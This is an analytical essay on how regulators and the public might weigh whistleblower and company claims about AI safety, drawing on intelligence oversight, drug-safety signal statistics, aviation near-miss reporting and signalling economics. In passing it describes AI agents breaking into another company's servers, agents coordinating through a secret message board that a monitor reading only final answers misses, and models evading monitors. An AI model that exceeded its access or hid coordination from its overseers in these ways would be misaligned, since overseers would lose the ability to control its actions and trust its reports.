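Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) argues that this record makes the senators' later hints worth heeding. That is fair, but one success is a short record, and people tend to forget veiled warnings that are never confirmed. Many different secrets could have left people "stunned" and "angry", so that prediction was much harder to prove wrong than the claim that a secret interpretation existed and differed from the public one. Wyden's warning in 2011 also deserved more weight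 because he was criticising an administration of his own party.

The Senate passed the extension anyway. Wyden tried again at a public hearing in March 2013, when he asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew that this was false but couldn't publicly say so, and the answer stood until Snowden's disclosures that June. The Senate does have a procedure for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but it requires a committee vote, and possibly a vote of the full Senate, so a single member can't use it alone.

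Much of this secrecy was unnecessary. A phone number under surveillance may have to stay secret, but the government's interpretation of a law is a different kind of information. *Secret Law*, a collection of documents about Wyden's campaign, includes a letter in which he and Udall complained that a process officials had promised in 2009 for releasing redacted court opinions had produced "literally zero results" after two and a half years. After Snowden's leaks, the government released many redacted opinions.

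### Where AI companies differ

A few AI company employees could use the urgent-concern procedure itself, because it covers the staff of intelligence contractors, but they could report only problems in an intelligence activity. The engineer who found unmonitored tests of a commercial model couldn't use it just because her company also sold that model to the NSA. The missing monitoring would have to affect the agency's work.

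An AI company employee is in some ways better off than an intelligence employee. She doesn't need her chief executive's instructions to contact California's Attorney General, and the trade-secret immunity lets her show evidence of a suspected breach of law to an official without the company's consent. An intelligence employee who disclosed a secret to the wrong member of Congress could go to prison. Much of the information an AI company keeps secret is also commercial, so a regulator can hire people to read its records without getting them security clearances.

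An AI company insider's main disadvantage is that her company has nobody like the inspector general, who has a legal right to see intelligence records, however secret. Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have the access that the companies agreed to give them. The intelligence committees are also permanent, and the agencies have a reason to answer awkward questions because they depend on Congress for their budgets every year. AI companies don't have that reason, since their money comes from investors and customers.

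In 2019 the White House could publish the call record as soon as the president agreed, because the secret belonged to the government, but a regulator that reads a company's test logs usually can't publish them on its own authority. Unlike a phone call, though, a disputed safety test may be repeatable, as long as the company has kept the same version of the model.

A regulator could copy the deadlines and the duty to keep the reporter informed, but someone other than the accused should decide where a report is sent. The regulator should also avoid calling a report "credible" when it means only that it is passing the report on. It could instead say, "We have not investigated this, but it would be serious if true, and we have found no reason to dismiss it," which is longer but much harder to misread.

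## What drug-safety reporting shows about pooled reports

The inspectors general judged each complaint on its own. Drug regulators receive reports that are just as hard to prove individually, but they get enough of them to learn from the pattern. Thirty liver failures after a new pill give a regulator good reason to investigate, even though any single case may be a coincidence. Such a pattern is called a safety signal, and it does not by itself show that the pill caused the failures. AI companies must now file incident reports too, and a regulator could try to pool them in the same way.

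### How a regulator processes a report

Suppose a patient develops liver failure three weeks after starting a new drug. Her doctor can report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which must forward serious, unexpected cases to the FDA within 15 days. The report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event, but no proof that the drug caused the event.

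The patient's family may also report the case, so staff compare ages, dates and drugs to find duplicates. Coders then translate each description into standard terms. The FDA uses terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so "hepatic failure" in one report and "her liver stopped working" in another are counted together.

Medical reviewers may also judge how likely it is that the drug caused the event. A common scheme comes from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden (WHO-UMC). In outline:

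| Category | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping the drug and, if necessary, a relapse on restarting it |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, and another explanation is unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and another explanation is plausible |
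| Conditional | Reviewers need more data and expect to get it |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can fix that |

The Naranjo scale serves the same purpose with ten scored questions. A patient might score 2 points because the event followed the drug, 2 because nothing else explains it, 1 for recovering after stopping the drug and 1 for a laboratory test that confirms the event. The total of 6 makes the drug a "probable" cause (5 to 8 points). If she also had hepatitis, which could also explain the event, the 2 points for no other explanation would become −1, and the total of 3 would make the drug only a "possible" cause (1 to 4).

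Stopping and restarting a drug amounts to a small experiment on one person. Nobody can do this after the patient has died, so reviewers can hardly ever call a drug the "certain" cause of a death, however good the other evidence is.

Software screens the whole database for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often. If a pair looks worrying, researchers can study it using a comparison group. The regulator may then do nothing, add a warning to the label, restrict the drug's use, demand more data or take the drug off the market.

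### Two ratios for finding a signal

Counting reports isn't enough, because widely used drugs attract more of them. Regulators instead ask what share of a drug's reports name the reaction, and compare it with the share for other drugs:

| | Reports naming the reaction | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

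The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

PRR = a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

ROR = a/b ÷ c/d = 20/180 ÷ 100/9,900 = 11

Britain's drug regulator uses the PRR and the Dutch monitoring centre uses the ROR, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* gives the usual thresholds. There must be at least three reports of the reaction with the drug, and either the PRR must be at least 2 with a chi-squared of at least 4, or the lower end of the ROR's 95% confidence interval must be above 1. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. The example passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 137 and an interval from 6.7 to 18.

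A drug can have a PRR of 10 for a reaction without making that reaction ten times as common. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 reports on an older version of the drug named the reaction. That is 1%, the same share as for other drugs, so the PRR is 1. If the manufacturer then removes the cause of most other side effects, the new version might have only 200 reports, still including 20 of the reaction. The PRR rises to 10, although the reaction is no more common and the drug is safer.

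The ratios can't establish a cause either, because people who take a drug differ from those who don't. Reports about diabetes drugs will often mention high blood sugar, for example, because the patients have diabetes.

The comparison group can also hide a signal, an effect statisticians call masking. If another product adds 900 reports of the same reaction to that group, c becomes 1,000 out of 10,900, and the PRR falls from 10 to about 1.1. In a letter of 11 May, Senator Ron Johnson (2026), a long-standing critic of covid vaccines, accused FDA officials of ignoring the problem. He says that an FDA expert warned colleagues in March 2021 that masking was hiding signals about the vaccines, and that a newer method then revealed about 25 more signals for serious events. In a second letter, on 16 June, Johnson (2026) named the expert as Ana Szarfman and said that senior officials told her to "cease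 and desist".

If Johnson's account is right, officials handled an insider's warning about their monitoring badly, since they could have run both methods side by side. But the 25 findings were only signals. The government was also comparing rates of illness in medical records, and masking in the report database doesn't affect that kind of study.

### Missing reports and publicity

Most harm from drugs never reaches these databases. Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not. The figure was 85% for specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, so severity increases reporting, but not by much.

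Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for underreporting, because nobody knows which rate applies to a new drug. At a rate of 94%, each report would stand for about 17 reactions, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so the number could be from about 6 to 50.

Fear of retaliation probably explains little of this underreporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that strongly linked underreporting to what health workers know and think about reporting. An AI engineer might likewise say nothing about a strange test result because she doesn't know that anyone collects such results.

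Under-reporting distorts the ratios little if it is equal across drugs and reactions. If people report 6% of everything, the shares stay the same. Publicity distorts the ratios more because it affects one drug and one reaction at a time. Suppose a drug is harmless and 2 of its 200 reports name a reaction, the same 1% share as for other drugs. A television programme then makes people ten times as likely to report that reaction after taking that drug. The count rises to 20 reports out of 218, and the PRR rises from 1 to 9.2.

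Publicity about a drug's side effects can prompt more people to report them, which regulators call stimulated reporting. The same effect makes a surge of AI complaints after a front-page story hard to interpret, though some of the new complaints may be true ones that people had kept to themselves. An email dated before the story avoids this problem because the story could not have prompted it.

### What the reports missed about Vioxx

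Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, was meant to be gentler on the stomach. It went on sale in 1999 and turned out to cause heart attacks. Voluntary reports were a poor way to discover this, because heart attacks are common among older people anyway. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users would have had a heart attack in a given year without the drug, and that the drug raised this to 15. It would then have caused a third of users' heart attacks, but a doctor seeing any single patient would have had little reason to blame a painkiller.

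Clinical trials found the problem because they had comparison groups. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, and the trial couldn't rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. In a later trial of nearly 2,600 patients, 46 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

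Peter Jüni and colleagues then pooled the earlier trials and concluded that the evidence had been strong enough by the end of 2000. Regulators had therefore been slow to use evidence they could already have combined.

David Graham, an insider at the FDA, used the medical records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan to compare users of different painkillers. In November 2004 he told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. His study, published the following year, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Other scientists could assess the study on its methods, whatever they thought of his dispute with his managers.

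Voluntary reports are much better at revealing harms that are rare, distinctive and quick to appear. In 1999, US health officials suspended use of RotaShield, a new rotavirus vaccine, after just 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in babies. A study with a comparison group then found that the risk was about 20 times higher from three to 14 days after the first dose. An AI agent breaking into another company's servers would be similar, because even one case stands out. A chatbot that made users slightly more likely to stop taking their medicine would be more like Vioxx, and individual complaints would not measure the harm, however many there were.

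### Publishing reports that nobody has proved

A 2007 law, passed partly in response to Vioxx, requires the FDA to publish new safety signals every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug means the agency is evaluating a potential signal, not that it has confirmed a risk. Each entry stays on the list until the FDA decides what to do, so readers can see both the concern and its outcome.

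In August 2025 the FDA began publishing the underlying drug reports daily instead of quarterly, according to HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025). In March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases, which together had received about 6 million reports a year. AEMS will also manage whistleblower submissions, which need far more protection than routine side-effect reports.

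Faster publication lets outside researchers look for signals the FDA has missed. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, that releasing raw, unvetted data is dangerous because people will draw wrong conclusions. Fiscus (2026), in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, expects more false claims of vaccine injury. She notes that users must click past a warning that the data can't establish rates, but that the search results omit important details of what happened to each patient. The counts are the easiest part of the data to misread, and they are published without those details.

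A raw total of deaths reported after vaccination means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance. If 10 million people with a 1% yearly risk of dying are vaccinated, about 550 of them will die within two days by coincidence. Johnson's May letter makes no such comparison and treats 39,077 reports of deaths after covid vaccination worldwide as grounds for alarm in themselves.

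Activists also inflate the totals. *Children's Health Defense Is Spreading Another Myth About MMR Vaccine Deaths* (vaxopedia.org, 2026), a post by a campaigner who opposes the group, describes how Children's Health Defense multiplied about six reported deaths a year by 100, assuming that people report only 1% of vaccine reactions. That percentage covers all reactions, including sore arms, and people are much more likely to report a death. The calculation also counts every reported death as caused by the vaccine.

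Senior officials can also overstate what reports show. In November 2025 Prasad, the FDA's vaccine chief, told his staff in a memo that at least ten children had died "after and because of" covid vaccination. The memo, *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* (Prasad, 2025), based this on a staff review of 96 reported deaths but described none of the cases. Inside Medicine's *FDA vaccine chief's memo cited 10 pediatric Covid-19 vaccine deaths* later reported that he had sent it before the reviewers finished. Twelve former FDA commissioners criticised his claims, according to KFF's *FDA Memo Linking COVID Vaccines to Child Deaths May Boost Uncertainty* (2025).

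Outsiders could not check the memo until May 2026, when Johnson published the finished review. Using the WHO-UMC categories, staff had classified the vaccine as a probable cause of two deaths, a possible cause of five and an unlikely cause of 62. They classified it as a certain cause in no cases and judged 27 deaths unassessable. Records in Johnson's June letter show that staff had moved three cases out of the "probable" and "possible" groups since November, but the records do not explain why.

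CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal* describes some of the cases. One "probable" death was of a seven-year-old boy who had inflammation of the heart, and laboratory tests found none of the viruses that usually cause it. One "possible" death was of a 13-year-old girl who had the same condition but also had a virus that can cause it.

The review gave the FDA good reason to act. Heart inflammation was already a known side effect, it featured in five of the seven deaths, and all seven had autopsies. Staff recommended a label warning that it could be fatal. But the review did not support the claim that ten children died "because of" vaccination, since a "possible" case may have another explanation that is just as likely. Prasad also argued that the true number must be higher because many deaths go unreported. Counting unreported deaths could raise the number, but removing mistaken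 attributions would lower it, and the reports can't show which effect is larger. His critics' point that no death was rated "certain" is also weak, because hardly any death could meet that standard.

### Aviation's neutral collector

Aviation pools reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

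The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. Safety analysts read it and may telephone the reporter with questions. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it.
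3. They remove names and other identifying details, then return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
4. The account goes into a public database that airlines and researchers can search.

Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

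NASA's aviation safety reporting system has limits that would matter in a dispute. NASA doesn't verify most reports, and nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions after it returns the identification strip. Like drug reports, these reports can't show how often a problem occurs. They are useful because a lesson about a confusing chart can be worth sharing even if the pilot who reported it misremembered the altitude.

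An AI version would have to remove much more than names. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but an account of 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board would identify OpenAI. The neutral body could publish the lesson without describing the incident, for example that a monitor reading only each agent's final answer will miss messages between agents. It would also need to keep a secure way to contact the reporter for longer than NASA does, since an AI failure may take months to understand.

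### What AI companies have to report

California and the EU rely on reports from the companies themselves, not from individuals. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, set out the deadlines:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
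| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code applies to companies that have signed it, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. After its first notice of an incident, a company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report on the chain of events, the root cause and any patterns it has found. A regulator could learn far more from these reports than from a typical drug report.

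California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to report it to California would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case better, although OpenAI could argue that the AI Act exempts tests on unreleased models.

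Neither set of rules would make the engineer's company report an unmonitored test in which nothing went wrong. Such a test is a near miss, as the United crew's escape was. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these contain the developers' own conclusions. To learn about near misses, a regulator still depends mostly on insiders and the whistleblower channels open to them.

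The number of reports also depends on how many incidents a company notices. Suppose one company has 10 reportable incidents and its monitors catch 90% of them, while another has 30 and catches 20%. The first files nine reports and the second files six. A regulator that ranked companies by their number of reports would punish the safer one and encourage others to look less hard for incidents.

Insiders' reports can help estimate how many incidents are missing from a company's own reports. Suppose a company files 10 incidents in a year, insiders separately report 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The company's list contains half of the incidents the insiders reported. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 20. Epidemiologists use this method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease doctors have missed. It assumes the lists are independent. If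 insiders mainly report what the company has hidden, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

### Whether there are enough comparable cases

The drug regulators' ratios will rarely work with only a few companies. Suppose 3 of one developer's 12 incident reports involve a model evading its monitor, compared with 4 of 40 from all the others. The proportional reporting ratio is a worrying 2.5, but chi-squared is only 1.8 and the confidence interval for the reporting odds ratio runs from about 0.6 to 16, so the developer's models might be much worse than its rivals' or slightly better.

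A change over time is almost as hard to detect. If a company averages one serious incident a year and its true rate triples, it has only a 35% chance of having four or more in the next year. A regulator that waited for four incidents before reacting would usually miss the change, while one that reacted to two would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of the years when the rate hadn't changed.

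Drug researchers can partly correct for small counts. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* uses Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls extreme ratios of observed to expected reports towards 1 when there are few reports. One common version adds 0.5 to both counts. If there is one report where chance would produce 0.1, the raw ratio is 10 but the shrunken ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5. This prevents overreaction to a single report but doesn't make up for the lack of evidence.

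A pill has the same ingredients for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards in between, so ten incidents spread over six versions may have no common cause. A regulator could partly solve this by grouping incidents by the part that failed, such as the monitor, the test environment or the reward used in training, because these often outlast a particular model. The regulator would need a shared dictionary like MedDRA, and companies would have to agree on what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they were acting together, so counting them as 700 independent failures would be misleading.

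Unlike drug regulators, AI companies have a record of how often their product was used, so they can divide the number of incidents by the number of agent runs to get a rate. If a company checked 300,000 comparable, independent runs and found no escapes, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 100,000, provided its monitors would have caught any escapes. Regulators should therefore ask for the number of runs and for tests of the monitors alongside every count of incidents.

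Investigators can also rerun a test, which is safer than giving a patient a suspect drug again. If an agent evades its monitor in 12 of 100 reruns, but in none of 100 after engineers change the reward, investigators have good evidence that the reward contributed, even if the original incident happened only once. They can do this only if the company keeps the model, its settings and the test environment. For rare, serious incidents, a regulator will learn more from keeping these and investigating each case thoroughly than from waiting for enough reports to calculate a ratio.

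## What the public can conclude from statements that leave out the evidence

A regulator can order a company to preserve a disputed test and send somebody to rerun it, but the public usually gets only an insider's statement and the company's reply. Economists have long studied situations where one side knows the facts and the other has to interpret what the informed side says or leaves out.

### Cheap talk

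Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still carry information, but less of it the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's. Suppose a model's danger could be anything from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the company wants the public to react as if the danger were 0.1 lower than it is. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the company can't credibly report the exact level, because everyone expects it to understate the danger. At most, it can tell the public whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it wanted the public to react as if the danger were at least 0.25 lower, nothing it said would be informative.

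In October 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that they were focused on safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). A careless company would say the same, so this is very little evidence that these companies are careful. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer made a more useful statement when she said companies shouldn't train a model without an extremely strong case that humans can keep control of it. People can now ask to see that case for OpenAI's latest model.

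The public can also conclude little from a company's promise if nobody can check whether the company kept it. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, reports that the team got 1–2%. According to Lawfare, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after the pledge.

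### When silence counts against a company

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that silence damages a company that could prove what it says. Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can publish its score or keep quiet but can't fake it. If all of them keep quiet, the public assumes the average, 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes, and the public can work out that the silent company scored 10.

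Silence is strong evidence of a bad score only if the public knows that the company has a score and is free to publish it. With confidential safety claims, a law or contract may forbid publication, or the evidence may include instructions for making a weapon. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have a serious safety failure, and 80 of the 100, half of them with a failure, can't publish their evidence. Of the 20 that can, only the 10 without a failure do. That leaves 90 silent companies, 50 of which have a failure, so a company's silence raises the probability that it has one only from 50% to about 56%.

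An offer of private inspection can restore much of the argument. Suppose 60 of the 80 companies could show their evidence to a trusted intermediary, and the 30 sound ones among them do so. Then 50 of the 60 companies that neither publish nor open their records have the failure, or 83%. A company that says it would like to show its evidence but can't should therefore expect to be asked whom it could show.

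A company's offer to let someone review its evidence is weak support for its claim if the company picks a friendly reviewer, limits the questions or can withhold the result, because a company that is failing on safety could make the same offer. Even a generous offer is weak support until somebody accepts it. An insider can also offer to show her evidence to a regulator or an independent expert, but refusing to do so counts less against her claim than it would against a company's, because she may be afraid of losing her job.

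Companies sometimes stay silent when no secrecy rule requires them to. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that SpaceXAI did not attend the New York hearing despite a subpoena. It could have attended and declined to answer particular questions, so its absence deserves some suspicion, although it may just dispute the city's authority.

### Costly signals

Insiders who can't publish their evidence can sometimes show they are sincere by giving something up. Michael Spence described the principle in 1973, using education as an example. An employer can infer from a degree that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth the effort. Similarly, a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be less likely to make it.

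Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024 passes this test well. By his account, he risked equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone with no criticism to make would have lost nothing by signing. He ultimately kept the equity, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so the signal is no weaker.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would vest. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics suspect talk of AI's dangers is a way to make the products seem powerful. Coxon answers that he no longer gains from a higher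 valuation of Anthropic. He still owns OpenAI equity, so this isn't a complete answer, but someone trying to raise its value would be unlikely to call for more regulation of the company.

David Robinson's signal is harder to measure. He resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He gave up a senior job, but coverage of his resignation mentions no forfeited equity. He disclosed that he had hired a PR firm and said that the decision to speak was his alone. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reports that some online commenters wanted a rule requiring everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose their shareholdings. That would help people judge the size of a sacrifice. But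 another commenter pointed out that people without money often can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make what someone says false.

Even a huge sacrifice is only weak evidence that a critic is right. Suppose a critic is 80% likely to be sincere, and a sincere critic is 20 times as likely to give up a fortune as an insincere one. A critic who makes that sacrifice is then about 99% likely to be sincere. If sincere critics are right about a particular danger 30% of the time and insincere ones 10% of the time, the sacrifice raises the probability that this critic is right only from 26% to 30%.

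### What the three saw, inferred and predicted

Each of them mixed things they had learned at work with conclusions and forecasts, which need different kinds of checking.

| | Saw or learned at work | Inferred | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a joint safety board | OpenAI would not act responsibly as its models grew more powerful | A 70% chance that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity |
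| Coxon | AI writes most of the companies' code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Neither company is acting responsibly | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path |
| Robinson | He never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe | OpenAI's culture is broken, and its trial-and-error approach guarantees failures | The failures will grow as models improve |

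Kokotajlo's claim about India is the only one in the table that a company has publicly denied and then conceded. Microsoft told the New York Times in 2024 that the tests had not used GPT-4, then reversed itself after the article appeared. This is a good reason to take his other factual claims seriously, but it has little bearing on the 70% figure. His claims about later events also deserve less weight. He told the New York council that OpenAI took days to find out about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but he had left OpenAI two years before the attack, so he was passing on what others had found.

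Coxon's public accusation is much broader than what he says he saw. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon never called the safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. An investigator could test his claim about code review most easily.

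Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, although he believed it was trying its best. Admitting this could embarrass his employer, so it is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that senior staff share it. His statement about the missing plan deserves more weight than his percentage, because he runs the work that would produce a plan. He and his colleagues have seen much the same evidence about the risk, so their agreement on it is far from independent confirmation.

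The forecasts also can't simply be averaged, because they are about different events. Coxon was talking about losing control, Hubinger about extinction within ten years, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who told the council the chance was "roughly one in three", about an AI takeover. People who quit over a danger are also likely to be the ones who rate it highest. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. Because he said "could", he won't have been proved wrong even if nothing goes wrong by then.

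Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's resignation, but the public can conclude very little from a day's silence. OpenAI did answer Robinson, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a spokesman, Drew Pusateri, saying that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its security and real-time monitoring. Outsiders can check the statement about pauses against OpenAI's announcements. The quoted reply doesn't address Robinson's point about who works there. OpenAI could answer that point without revealing secrets, for example by saying how many of its safety staff came from aviation or nuclear power.

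### Documents that journalists can't print in full

Documents are usually stronger evidence than recollections, even when readers see only a few lines. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal material before she left in 2021. She gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator, and a group of other news organisations later obtained redacted copies.

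Journalists with documents like these typically check them in several ways:

1. They ask how the source got a document and whether the source's job gave them access to it.
2. They compare its names, dates and layout with documents they know to be genuine, and look for details that a forger is unlikely to have known.
3. They ask other insiders about it, separately and without telling them what to expect.
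4. They put its specific contents to the company before publishing. If the company disputes only the interpretation, it has more or less confirmed the document.
5. They publish short extracts, and tell readers how they confirmed the document and what they left out.

Checking an insider's claim can expose the insider. In 2017 the Intercept, a news site, showed US officials a copy of a secret NSA report. Investigators saw creases in it and concluded that someone had printed it. Only six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the Intercept from her work computer. She went to prison. It would have been safer to read the officials a retyped passage.

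Facebook didn't call Haugen's documents fake. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of an effort to "selectively use leaked documents to paint a false picture of our company". The objection had some merit. According to one much-quoted slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

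Selection matters much more for claims about how often something happens than for claims that it happened at all. If a document shows that executives received a warning on a certain date, the rest of the archive can't change that, although it may show that they acted on the warning. Five logs of unmonitored tests prove that at least five tests went unmonitored, but the insider may have left out a thousand logs of monitored ones. Facebook published two of its slide decks with its own notes, and the Journal released a larger set. Facebook still held the rest of the research and could have let outside researchers choose what to read. A company that complains of selective leaks but refuses to allow this invites the suspicion that Grossman and Milgrom described, unless it has a good reason, such as protecting users' privacy.

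### What common statements are worth

The statements below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Statement about a claim | What it warrants | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous allegation | Keeping the claim in mind, and a cheap check if the harm would be serious | Who has questioned the source, and could they judge the answers? |
| Named allegation | More attention, because the person can be held to it | Which parts did they see for themselves? |
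| "Under review" | Confidence that somebody has received it | Who is reviewing it, by when, and will they publish the result? |
| "Credible" | Confidence that it passed a first check, which in law can be a low one | Credible by what test, and which part? |
| "Substantiated" | Provisional belief in whichever part the investigators confirmed | Who investigated, and what exactly did they find? |
| Detailed report with a redaction statement, like METR's on the Hugging Face attack | Belief in the main findings, within the report's scope | What did the investigators not see or not ask? |

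The order isn't strict. A named witness with a dated email can easily outrank a statement that a complaint is "under review", which adds almost nothing if the reviewer has to open a file on every complaint. A finding without a report is also weaker than it sounds, whether or not it supports the complaint. Tech Brew reports that the 2024 inquiry into Sam Altman's removal never produced a written report, so OpenAI may have nothing fuller to release than its short summary.

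Company replies can be ranked in the same way:

| Reply | What it is worth | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| General denial, such as "we take safety seriously" | Almost nothing | Which part of the claim does the company say is false? |
| Criticism of the accuser | Little, unless the claim rests on their word alone | If all of this is true, was the test still unmonitored? |
| Specific denial | Something, because records or witnesses could prove it false | Who outside the company could check? |
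| Admission and promised repair | Good evidence that the problem existed | Has anybody independent tested the repair? |
| Selected records | Good evidence about those records | Who chose them, and from how many? |
| Offer of inspection | A lot, if the reviewer is independent and can publish either way | Has anybody accepted, and on what terms? |

Criticism of the accuser can be hard to assess. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and knowing wouldn't show whether the product was safe for children, which was one of her concerns.

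A specific denial deserves some credit because it can be shown to be false, as Microsoft's was. Companies know this, so their lawyers often prefer wording that nobody can disprove. A company that never looked can truthfully say, "We have found no evidence that monitoring was inadequate." It takes a much greater risk if it falsely says, "Every internal agent test in March had a working monitor."

### Making a vague claim checkable

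An insider can often make a claim much more precise without giving away the secret. Suppose the engineer tells a journalist that "safety testing at my company is broken". Nobody could prove this true or false. After some questions, and with a lawyer's advice, she might say instead:

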